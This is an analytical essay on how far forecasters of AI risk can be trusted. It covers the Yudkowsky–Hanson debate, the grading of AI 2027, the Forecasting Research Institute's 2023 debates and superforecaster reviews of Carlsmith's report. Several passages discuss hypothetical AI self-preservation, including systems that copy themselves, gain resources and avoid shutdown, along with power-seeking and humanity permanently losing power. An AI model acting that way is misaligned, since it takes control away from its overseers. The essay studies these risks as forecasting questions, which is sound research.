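Yudkowsky was most clearly wrong about computing power. He estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a human's. But modern AI took off in 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to train a much larger neural network than before. The computing power used in training then doubled about every six months until 2020. The post concludes that Hanson did a little better overall, though other weightings could make them equal or put Hanson far ahead.

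People who know the debate well disagree sharply about who did better. Gwern was amazed that anyone could think Hanson had won, because today's systems use simple, general designs that can be described in a few dozen lines of code, and a single design now does work that used to need many specialised ones. Habryka would deduct many more points from Hanson than from Yudkowsky, and cited Christiano in support. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky had not clearly done better, and Habryka corrected his comment. Christiano thought Hanson's dates for AI looked bad, but that progress had been gradual and spread across many projects, much as Hanson expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that fast progress in machine learning has made Hanson's position less relevant, because it depended on brain copies coming first.

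Yudkowsky thinks reality turned out even further from Hanson's view than his own position was. He remembers arguing that general designs would work across many fields, and giving the example that humans design cars without a special brain area for it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the 2023 post that scored their predictions, didn't find that argument in a search of the text for "car" and "cortex". But a commenter on the post thought the scoring was too generous to Hanson, because his outlook seemed to imply that every skill would need its own engineering and so deep learning couldn't work at all.

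The same event can be evidence for both sides. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this to show how little accumulated human knowledge is worth. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed narrow systems to do this. Language models, which are much more general, learn from a large share of what people have written.

A reviewer of the post suggested that if people still disagree about whether a prediction came true after its time has passed, it may have been astrology from the start. That seems right for the last two rows of the table. The result on computing power is firmer because Yudkowsky gave a concrete estimate that anyone can look up.

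The count of three to two in Hanson's favour is weaker evidence than it seems. Two of his three successes both result from nearly every AI developer adopting the same kind of neural network. Hanson puts the risk of doom below 1% and Yudkowsky puts it above 99%, although they may not mean the same thing by doom, and a handful of side predictions can't decide between those figures. Scoring the debate for Hanson also doesn't commit a reader to expecting gradual change. Even Christiano, now the best-known defender of the gradual view, gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten.

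### Being first and being reliable

Ngo rejected Garfinkel's whole approach. He called Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic, and said that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed track record. Most people who couldn't be embarrassed by their old mistakes have made no big claims. Searching for such mistakes therefore rewards people who say little or repeat the prevailing opinion instead of their own. That is partly why Ngo preferred to correct Yudkowsky's overconfidence instead of giving his views less weight.

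Many of the researchers who now find Yudkowsky's scenarios too extreme work at organisations that, in Gwern's opinion, wouldn't exist without Yudkowsky. Gwern argued that if their partial retreat from Yudkowsky's views counts against him, the much larger movement towards those views since the 1990s should count in his favour.

Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative, but thought that whether people should give extra weight to his probabilities was a separate question. The first person to take seriously the theory that covid leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge today of whether it did. Similarly, suppose someone in 2020 had put the chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%. Most people would have moved some way towards that figure when Russia invaded Ukraine, but that wouldn't show that 50% had been a reasonable estimate.

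The logarithmic score makes the difference easy to see. Suppose the evidence justifies a 10% chance of some disaster, but a pioneer says 50% and everyone else says 0.1%. The pioneer can expect a penalty of −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Everyone else can expect

0.1 × (−ln 0.001) + 0.9 × (−ln 0.999) ≈ 0.69

which is the same. Someone who hears the pioneer's arguments and moves from 0.1% to 10% can expect only 0.33. That person is the best one to ask for a number, though without the pioneer they might never have considered the disaster at all. (The Brier score is harder on the pioneer, who can expect 0.25 where the others can expect 0.10.)

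Garfinkel thinks people should usually defer somewhat more to pioneers, if only because they have had longer to think. But a pioneer may be attached to the theory, or may have reached it first by being more confident than the evidence justified. People who dismissed the theory at first and later accepted it have at least shown that they can change their minds. Garfinkel's example is Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky at first saw little merit in Yudkowsky's concerns, but he later shared many of them and wrote about what he had got wrong.

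Influence is also a poor guide to how reliable someone's beliefs are. Garfinkel imagines that Yudkowsky never published anything and that a freak magnetic storm put his ideas into his readers' heads instead. Yudkowsky would then have had no effect on the world, but his beliefs would be just as reliable as they are now. It can also be hard to establish who had an idea first. Gwern described *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential 2014 book, as Yudkowsky's ideas with their origin disguised. Another commenter cited a mailing-list exchange from December 1998 in which Bostrom explains to Yudkowsky that a highly intelligent AI needn't be moral, which is one of the central ideas in the case for AI risk.

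Ngo and Garfinkel are partly answering different questions. Ngo is asking which ideas deserve attention, and Yudkowsky's early start matters a lot for that. Garfinkel wants to know whether the risk is closer to 5% or 99%, which affects how much money a funder should move from preventing pandemics to reducing AI risk. A reader can therefore study Yudkowsky's arguments first and still rely on other sources for a probability.

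### What hand-picked examples can support

How much a list of mistakes shows depends on how many predictions the critic searched to find them. Suppose that a careful forecaster is badly wrong 5% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time, and that a critic reports two bad mistakes. If a forecaster is badly wrong with probability *r*, the chance of finding at least two mistakes among *n* independent predictions is

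1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ − *nr*(1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing the careless forecaster's chance by the careful one's shows how strongly the critic's report points to carelessness.

| Predictions the critic searched | Odds in favour of "careless" |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16 to 1 |
| 5 | 12 to 1 |
| 20 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.04 to 1 |

Two mistakes are strong evidence if they come from a search of five predictions, but almost worthless if they come from a search of a hundred, because nearly everyone gets at least two wrong in that many. Garfinkel later admitted that the post should have explained where its examples came from. Years earlier, Garfinkel had read many old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, and came away thinking that some dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. Garfinkel used the first examples that came to mind. The original plan was to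 argue that these were Yudkowsky's main guiding beliefs, but Garfinkel dropped the claim because the category was vague and more thought might have added successful predictions to it.

That abandoned claim would have given the list its force. Yudkowsky has written millions of words, and anyone could find mistakes in them. But a critic looking for beliefs on which he helped to found an institute would have had very few to choose from. Selection is therefore less of a problem for the nanotechnology prediction than for the rest of the list.

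The nanotechnology episode also affects how much a reader should learn from Yudkowsky's alarm about AI. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance the danger is real, and that Yudkowsky would be 90% likely to warn of it if it were real but only 10% likely if it weren't. His warning should raise the reader's estimate to 50%. If the nanotechnology episode persuades the reader that Yudkowsky would be 60% likely to warn of a danger that wasn't real, the estimate should rise only to 14%. The reader hasn't learned in either case whether Yudkowsky's arguments are sound.

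Clear failures on major predictions count against the claim that Yudkowsky's judgement about technology is exceptional, even if the failures were cherry-picked, although they can't show how often he is wrong. Garfinkel thinks cherry-picking is normally wrong, but hopes it is fair when someone is already highly respected and often draws attention to their own successes. Habryka claimed he could write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism. If so, Garfinkel's examples give no reason to trust Yudkowsky less than those people, but Garfinkel had argued only that Yudkowsky deserves no more trust than others.

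The examples don't show which way to correct Yudkowsky's forecasts either. Garfinkel chose cases in which Yudkowsky expected too much too soon, but some of his other misses went the opposite way. He lost money on a bet because AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero's predecessor, improved faster than he expected, and Bensinger suspects that between 2010 and 2014 Yudkowsky expected AGI later than most people who worried about it. He also wrongly predicted that physicists would prove mistaken about the Higgs boson. Together these misses suggest that he is too sure of himself, not that he always expects technology too early. A reader who accepts this should move Yudkowsky's probabilities away from 0% and 100%, but not automatically make his predicted dates later.

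### AI 2027

Critics have less room to choose their examples when forecasters publish a detailed list of predictions. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and becomes superintelligent in 2027. Supporters cited the authors' earlier forecasts as a reason to take it seriously. The scenario gives many figures for specific dates, and two of its authors have since checked them.

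In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the actual pace of change in each quantity with the pace in the scenario, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI's value rose from $300 billion to $500 billion by October 2025 instead of June. Counting from April, that took about six months instead of two, or roughly a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the best score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%.

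Overall, they found that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. At that pace, a year of events in the scenario takes about 18 months. In July 2026 they added that newer data suggested about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are averaged.

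These figures are less reliable than they look. The 65% comes from averaging the predictions by category. Averaging them individually would have given 75%, and taking the median would have given 84%, so the choice of method changes the result as much as the new data did. The later update also left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the slow SWE-bench result, which may explain part of the improvement.

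One low score, 17%, came mostly from the forecasters having overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, rather than from slow progress. According to the AI Futures Project, their estimate for late 2025 was about what they had originally believed for the start of that year, so progress measured from the mistaken starting point looked tiny. When the blog Second Thoughts quoted the 17%, one of the forecasters replied that it mostly reflected their revised view of early 2025.

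*AI 2027* meets Jotto999's conditions much better than Yudkowsky's early writing does. Its authors published it in advance, and it contains plenty of figures, most of them clear. But a scenario gives one value for each date, not a probability, so nobody can check whether its authors are calibrated. Many of the predictions also depend on how fast AI improves, so they aren't independent tests. The authors also graded themselves, though the grades were not flattering.

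The grade is weak evidence for or against their view of the risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* summarises that view as a sequence in which AI automates AI research, its abilities surge, and the surge creates dangers for humanity. The predictions that have come due concern the period before the surge. Progress at 65% or 75% of the predicted pace delays the later events by a year or two, but it doesn't change how likely they are to follow. People who expect no surge also predicted much of what happened in 2025.

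The scenario has done worst on governments, companies and voters, whose responses would partly determine how dangerous a surge would be. In the scenario, by mid-2026 the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects and the leading American company is protecting itself against the best criminal hackers. As far as the authors can tell, neither has happened. Their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI.

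Lifland and Kokotajlo share a track record but draw different conclusions from it. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By the later update, their group had decided to forecast only what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. That may be more useful to governments considering a slowdown, but it makes the forecasts harder to score, because if AI arrives late after new regulation, nobody will be able to tell whether they were right.

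A better test would come after AI has automated coding but before any catastrophe. In February, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about a year after coding was automated, and Lifland expected it after about two. If four or five years pass without it, and no slowdown was imposed from outside, that would count against the claim that automating research leads to a surge in abilities. No prediction graded so far has tested that claim.

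## Can non-specialists settle the matter by examining the arguments?

For now, anyone who wants an opinion on whether automating AI research would lead to a surge in AI's abilities has to look at the arguments. Newcomers may judge them badly, but good forecasters are used to weighing evidence on unfamiliar subjects. If the arguments can settle the matter for any outsider, they should do so for forecasters who spend weeks on them, and those forecasters should reach estimates close to the specialists'.

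### Why the 2022 debates moved few people

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament rewarded persuasive arguments, but after months of debate the superforecasters and the AI experts still disagreed widely about AI risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) quote two participants on what went wrong. Peter McCluskey, who thought people were underrating AI, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey was also unprepared to argue against the view that recent advances were hype, having mostly forgotten, after so long on LessWrong, that smart people held it. Damien Laird saw comments and messages dwindle as the tournament went on.

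One sceptical participant also complained that most of the worried camp had only a surface knowledge of machine learning and hadn't dealt with serious criticism of their case. Another participant reported that a teammate ruled out any such catastrophe unless God decided to end the world, and that only about a third of the team joined the discussion. A biology expert admitted to simply going along with everyone else's predictions on AI.

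These are the memories of a few volunteers, and they disagree about who failed to engage. Some also blamed the format, because the tournament covered too many subjects for anyone to go deeply into one disagreement. The biologist's remark suggests that some of the AI estimates were copied, like the opinions of Goldman's second expert.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller project on AI alone. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. In the tournament, all of them had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about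 AI. Staff at the project's funder, Coefficient Giving, had recommended many of them, and the organisers expected each of the eleven to put the risk above 10%.

Participants argued on a private forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks. The sceptics also had a reading list on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with people who work on it. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31, which is still three times as long as the reader with ten hours has.

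Both groups estimated how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. In odds, the concerned group's median fell from about 333 times the sceptics' to about 208 times.

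Arguments seem to have caused only some of this movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public to AI, which was changing quickly because GPT-4 had just come out. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

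The choice of participants also made agreement unlikely. The sceptics had already spent months on a tournament that covered AI risk, and the organisers left out anyone whose final estimate of that risk was above 1%. The arguments had therefore already failed to persuade the sceptics who took part. Choosing them was a sensible way to find out why committed opponents disagree, but we can infer little from it about how a forecaster with no settled view would respond.

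### Whether they understood each other

At the end, the participants listed the best arguments on both sides. The sceptics' main arguments were that extinction would require a long series of unlikely steps, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for danger is based on theory, and that people would probably learn to control AI. The concerned participants listed much the same arguments for the sceptics' side. The sceptics could explain why alignment is hard and why competition might make companies careless. They could also explain instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

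Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. They call their evidence moderate in one place and strong in another, and "moderate" seems right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, which is that *survival* would take a long series of things going right. The omission is important because this argument is the exact reverse of the sceptics' leading one. Some participants also said that their opponents had misunderstood them. An Ideological Turing Test with independent judges would be a stricter check.

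### Questions that would change their minds

Participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. The answers were usually due by 2030. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. The table shows each group's median probability that the answer will be yes, followed by its median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe if the answer is yes and if it is no.

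| By 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
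| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

(Each figure is a separate median, often from a different person, so those in a row needn't fit together exactly.)

The question about dangerous abilities did the most to reduce disagreement between sceptics and concerned participants. It was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, but for the median pair it would close only about 5% of the gap. In that pair, Blake (an alias) put the risk at 0.2% and Yael (also an alias) put it at 22.9%. If evaluators find the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, which leaves them further apart. If evaluators don't find them, Yael would come down to 19.4%. On average the question narrows the gap because both expect that evaluators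 won't find the abilities.

So neither group would persuade the other by being right about this question. The median concerned participant would still put the risk at about 23% if the sceptics were right, and the median sceptic would raise their estimate only to 1% if the concerned group were right.

Arithmetic partly explains why sceptics are slow to change their estimates. Anyone who expects further evidence to raise their estimate should raise it now. For example, a person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect a better than 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

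To compare people with such different estimates, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much the answer to a question could be expected to improve someone's logarithmic score on the catastrophe question. Let *p* be the person's present estimate, *q* the chance of a yes, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ the estimates after a yes and a no. The expected gain is

*q* × D(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *q*) × D(*p*₀, *p*)

where

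D(*a*, *b*) = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))

Someone might put the probability of the catastrophe at 25% and see a 20% chance that the answer to a question will be yes. If they would move to 6.2% after a yes and 29.7% after a no, their expected information gain from the question is 0.029. Learning whether the catastrophe happens would give them 0.562, so the question provides about 5% of the information they could gain. Even the best question provided about that share for the median concerned participant, and nearly 10% for the median sceptic.

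Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would raise their forecast to 1% if superforecasters became worried but would ignore the alignment researchers completely. After spending 80 hours on the arguments, the sceptics still expected to learn more from their peers than from any test of an AI system. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a change of mind among trusted people would be a sign of new evidence.

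These answers are less reliable than they look. Participants spent about ten minutes on most of the questions. In one ten-minute round, the median concerned participant said that two AI-caused disasters, the later one larger, would put the risk at 37%. When the group spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, with individual answers from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies wouldn't change their estimates much, yet three of them changed their estimates during the project because of policy news.

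### A crux with an answer

The question about mathematics, which covered the Collatz conjecture, Hilbert's unsolved problems and the Millennium Prize problems, now has an answer. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with the company's model Claude.

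The question requires that someone found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI, and a panel of the funder's researchers decides whether that happened. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The panel might disagree about how to divide the credit for that proof, but with two such problems solved, it seems unlikely to rule no.

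The sceptics had given this 20% and the concerned group 10%, so the result favours the sceptics' forecast by 2 to 1. The concerned group's alarm in 2023 therefore didn't come from expecting more of AI in mathematics than the sceptics did. The result should also hardly change either group's view of the risk. The median sceptic had said that a yes would put the risk at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median concerned participant had expected a yes to make them slightly less worried.

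In 2025, before either solution appeared, Rosenberg and colleagues published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The question about dangerous abilities stays open until the end of 2030.

### Where the gap comes from

The groups were much closer on some longer-run questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that companies might not find powerful AI worth deploying. The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in average well-being.

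| When AI causes a very bad outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The groups disagree about more than timing, because they are largely worried about different things. The sceptics put the chance that people misusing AI will cause a large drop in well-being before 2100 at 4%, twice the concerned group's figure. They put the chance that AI will intentionally cause extinction in the same period at 0.02%, while the concerned group put it at 12%.

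Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to general differences in outlook. Sceptics assume that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrust long theoretical arguments until someone demonstrates the danger. Concerned participants start from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

The two sides also multiply different probabilities. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi pointed out that sceptics list the steps to extinction and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same with the steps to survival. If each list has four steps, each with a 50% chance, the sceptic gets a 6% chance of extinction, while the concerned person gets a 6% chance of survival and so a 94% chance of extinction. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but the sceptic assumes that people are safe if any step fails,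 while the concerned person assumes that they are doomed.

### Superforecasters and Carlsmith's report

It may be easier to find the source of a disagreement when everyone forecasts the same steps. Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the funder of the 2023 project, set out such steps in a 2021 report. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* splits the case for danger into steps, gives each a probability and multiplies the probabilities.

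The report first claims that by 2070 people will be able to build, at a reasonable cost, very capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them. Second, it claims that people will have strong incentives to do so. Third, it claims that it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to use. The table below gives the last three steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones hold.

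Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review the report. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares their figures with the report's.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
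| Whole argument, by 2070 | 5% | 1% |

Most of the disagreement is about whether the damage would grow into a permanent loss of power. Carlsmith's estimate for that step is eight times the superforecasters', while their estimates for the steps before and after it differ by factors of about 2.6 and 2.4. A reader with limited time could start with the arguments about that step.

The superforecasters' figures for the individual steps don't multiply to their total. The last three multiply to 0.5%, so even if the earlier steps were certain, the result would be only half of the 1% they reported. This can happen when each figure summarises many people's answers, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on any one of them.

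The sceptics in the 2023 project, most of them superforecasters too, often argued that dangerous systems would give some warning and that people would then regulate them, repair them or switch them off. If so, AI could do great damage without humanity permanently losing power. Three concerned participants lowered their own estimates after seeing the public response in 2023, which gives this argument some support. But a warning helps only if a system alarms people well before it becomes too capable to stop. Another reviewer of Carlsmith's report, who put the risk above 77%, thought there was only a narrow range of ability in which failures would be serious but still correctable, and expected civilisation to respond badly anyway. Superforecasters' experience of politics is much more relevant to judging how people would respond than to judging how much time they would have.

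The sceptics argue that killing everyone would be difficult. This is a good reason to think extinction less likely than other disasters, and their forecasts reflect it. They gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within five years, about eight times their figure for an existential catastrophe. But the concerned group gave 32%, so most of the disagreement remains. The sceptics' point also does little to weaken Carlsmith's argument, in which people can lose power permanently without dying.

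The 40% estimate for the last step is partly a value judgement. It implies that if humanity permanently lost power, this would probably not be an existential catastrophe. A good record of forecasting elections and oil prices doesn't give anyone special authority on that value judgement.

*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* argues that the steps push readers towards low estimates, because they lead people to ask how to avoid a catastrophe rather than how to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Carlsmith replied to similar worries in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that if a claim isn't broken into steps, people can miss how many things must be true for it to hold. An appendix to the report restates the argument with fewer premises, in both positive and negative forms. Readers can check their own estimates by working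 in both directions. If someone gets 5% for catastrophe by multiplying the steps to disaster, and 30% for survival by multiplying the steps to safety, the missing 65 percentage points come from how they framed the question.

Carlsmith moved somewhat towards the superforecasters after reading their reviews, but not heavily.

### Why they might still disagree

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary concluded from the 2023 project that if an argument doesn't move smart people with good records anywhere near your view, that is an extremely strong sign that it isn't good enough. The reader also thought that AI safety workers were more likely to be biased, because they would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds.

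The strength of this sign depends on how often a sound argument would move such people. If a sound argument would move them 95% of the time and an unsound one 5%, their not moving should cut the odds that the argument is sound by a factor of 19. But these sceptics were already below 1% after months of debate. If a sound argument would move them only 30% of the time, and an unsound one still 5%, their not moving should lower a reader's confidence in the argument only from 50% to 42%. The concerned group also heard the sceptics' best arguments and still ended at 20%, which by the same reasoning counts against those arguments.

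The reader would have felt quite differently if the superforecasters had raised their estimates to 1 or 2%. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave 1%, and for an earlier deadline. However, they were answering a broader question than extinction, and that figure doesn't show whether the report had raised their estimates.

Another reader suggested that people concerned about AI risk rely on long theoretical arguments because they expect a break with the past and have to explain why it would happen, whereas people who expect continuity can cite the past as evidence. The first reader agreed that this was probably the explanation, but said this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable.

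An experiment could test whether forecasters disagree with specialists because they haven't engaged with the arguments. It would recruit forecasters with no settled view and randomly assign some of them to study the case for risk in depth. If those who study it and can pass an Ideological Turing Test end up much closer to the specialists than the rest do, then lack of engagement was a large part of the disagreement. If their estimates look like those of the other forecasters, more hours of debate probably won't resolve it.

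If the groups differed only in their starting estimates, the same news should multiply both groups' odds by the same factor. But a yes to the question about dangerous abilities, compared with a no, would multiply the median sceptic's odds of catastrophe by about ten and the median concerned participant's by about 1.1. Participants also disagreed about what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten thought this would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference, with both groups divided. Some took such growth as a sign that people had AI under control, and others as a sign of how powerful AI had become. So participants would still disagree about what the evidence means even if they shared a starting estimate.

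Testing whether the concerned group's arguments are bad requires evidence from other subjects. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest checking whether people who trust long theoretical arguments about AI also trust them in other debates, and whether those people forecast more or less accurately than others. Lower accuracy would count against the concerned group's way of reasoning. If these people trust such arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to, as one reader of the summary suspected.

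The mathematical results allow a quicker check. In 2023 the participants wrote down what they would believe if AI solved one of the famous problems. It now has, so the institute could ask them again. The comparison would be rough, because much else has happened since. But if the sceptics are still near 0.12%, their other conditional forecasts deserve more trust, and the answers due by 2030 will probably change their views as little as they said. If they have gone up to 1% or more, events have changed their views more than eight weeks of argument did, and more than they predicted.

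## Does scoring people displace scrutiny of their reasons?

Eight weeks of argument moved few forecasters, so a community might argue less and spend more time working out who has been right before. Some people fear that arguments would then go unexamined, because time spent on someone's old predictions can't be spent on their reasoning. People who find flaws in arguments may also lose status to people with good scores, and readers who trust a forecaster may stop asking for reasons. The worry is justified only if people would otherwise have spent that time checking arguments, and given that status and trust to those who check them, which isn't obvious.

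A commenter on Garfinkel's post about Yudkowsky's past predictions objected that Yudkowsky had set out his case for doom at length, so anyone who doubted it could say where it went wrong. The commenter thought Yudkowsky was mistaken in two or three serious ways, but still regarded attacking his credibility instead of his arguments as a severe transgression, and didn't want a community that accepted such posts.

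Garfinkel held a weaker version of the same view, and would suspect that a community was unhealthy, or at least unproductive, if its most engaged members gave discussion of people's reliability more than, say, a fifth of the space they gave object-level argument. But a newcomer with no background in chemistry or engineering and ten hours to study the risks of nanotechnology might sensibly spend most of that time finding out what various people believe and how much weight to give each person's view.

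Another commenter was surprised that the forum's rules allowed the post. They feared that readers would judge everything a person later wrote by one confident mistake. Someone who had spent years on a speculative idea that failed might never get a second hearing, so fewer people would risk trying such ideas. Someone else replied that banning posts like Garfinkel's would harm the community more than allowing them.

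According to Scientific American, the philosopher Douglas Walton thinks that attacks on a person are usually fallacious but can be legitimate if they relate to the point at issue. Yudkowsky's old forecasts about nanotechnology don't affect whether the steps of his argument for a sudden AI takeoff hold. But if someone asks people to believe his estimate because he has been right before, his record is the reason he is giving them, so examining the record is a way of examining his reason.

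### One reader's gain and a group's loss

A reader who has time either to check an argument or to look up an expert's view of it can do better by looking up the expert's view. In the earlier example, where the reader misses half of all flaws, an argument that passes the reader's check has a 67% chance of being sound, while one that the expert endorses has an 80% chance even if the reader never looks at it. If the reader has time for both, doing both is better still.

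If everyone in a group follows that advice, the group is more likely to miss flaws. Suppose ten readers each have an independent 50% chance of spotting a particular flaw. If all ten check, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If only five check, it is about 3%. If nine rely on the tenth, it is 50%, about 500 times as high as when all ten check, even though each of the nine may have made a sensible choice.

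A small loss of effort by everyone does much less harm. If all ten readers keep checking but hurry, and each misses the flaw 60% of the time, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.6%. Real readers share blind spots, so all of these figures are too optimistic. This is the best argument for Garfinkel's distinction between newcomers and the most engaged people. Newcomers can defer without doing much harm, as long as enough capable people keep checking and publish what they find.

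One forum user argues that how much people should defer depends on what they are trying to do. Funders should defer often, because they should take good information wherever they can get it. Researchers looking for new ideas on an unsolved problem should avoid ending up with the same beliefs as everyone else, because someone has already tried the obvious approaches. Forecasters whom others rely on must be accurate, and must also avoid passing on other people's opinions as if they were new evidence. A funder who is right to defer often may therefore be a poor choice for others to defer to.

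### What a score rewards

Ngo complains that looking for old mistakes favours people who say little. This applies most to informal records like Garfinkel's list. Proper scoring has a related fault, since it can favour people who report the consensus over those who report their own impressions. In the following example, Ann, Ben and Cleo each study whether three events will happen, while Dan studies nothing and announces the average of their forecasts. All three events happen.

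| Forecaster | First event | Second event | Third event | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 60% | 30% | 0.22 |
| Ben | 60% | 30% | 90% | 0.22 |
| Cleo | 30% | 90% | 60% | 0.22 |
| Dan | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.16 |

Dan, who averages the others' forecasts, has the best score, and a reader who wants only a number should ask him. But if Ann, Ben and Cleo lose their audience and stop forecasting, Dan will have nothing to average. Ngo feared a self-reinforcing cycle in which people defer to others who are themselves deferring, while those who do original thinking in public lose influence because of a few hand-picked errors.

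An organiser could avoid some of this by scoring people on what they add to the group's forecast. If Dan joins the other three, their average forecast stays at 60% every time, so he adds nothing. If Ann leaves, the average becomes 45%, 60% and 75%, and its Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.175. The same happens if Ben or Cleo leaves. The three people who did the work therefore score better than Dan, who copied them. But the method needs everyone to answer the same questions, and many of the best-known commentators on AI risk have never entered a tournament.

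### Borrowed beliefs and repeated evidence

In *Dangers of deference* (2022), Benson-Tilsen argues that people who defer often adopt a conclusion without the detailed reasoning behind it, so they can't act on it effectively or revise it correctly when they learn something new. C and D, who reached 1% for different reasons, showed how large the resulting errors can be. Working on something is also discouraging if you don't see for yourself why it matters. And people who intend to defer whatever they find have little reason to investigate, so the group gets less new information.

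People may also adopt beliefs that nobody held to begin with, because they often guess what a leader thinks from the leader's behavior, which may be for show. If the head of an AI company plays down a danger to reassure investors, admirers may come to believe there is no danger. Scoring helps a little, because a forecaster who publishes a probability leaves people less to guess.

Repetition does more damage to a group. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and then hears an opinion that should triple those odds, raising the probability to 25%. If the listener hears the same opinion from two people and treats them as independent, the probability rises to 50%. With three people it reaches 75%, and with five, 96%. If all five got the opinion from the same source, the correct figure is still 25%.

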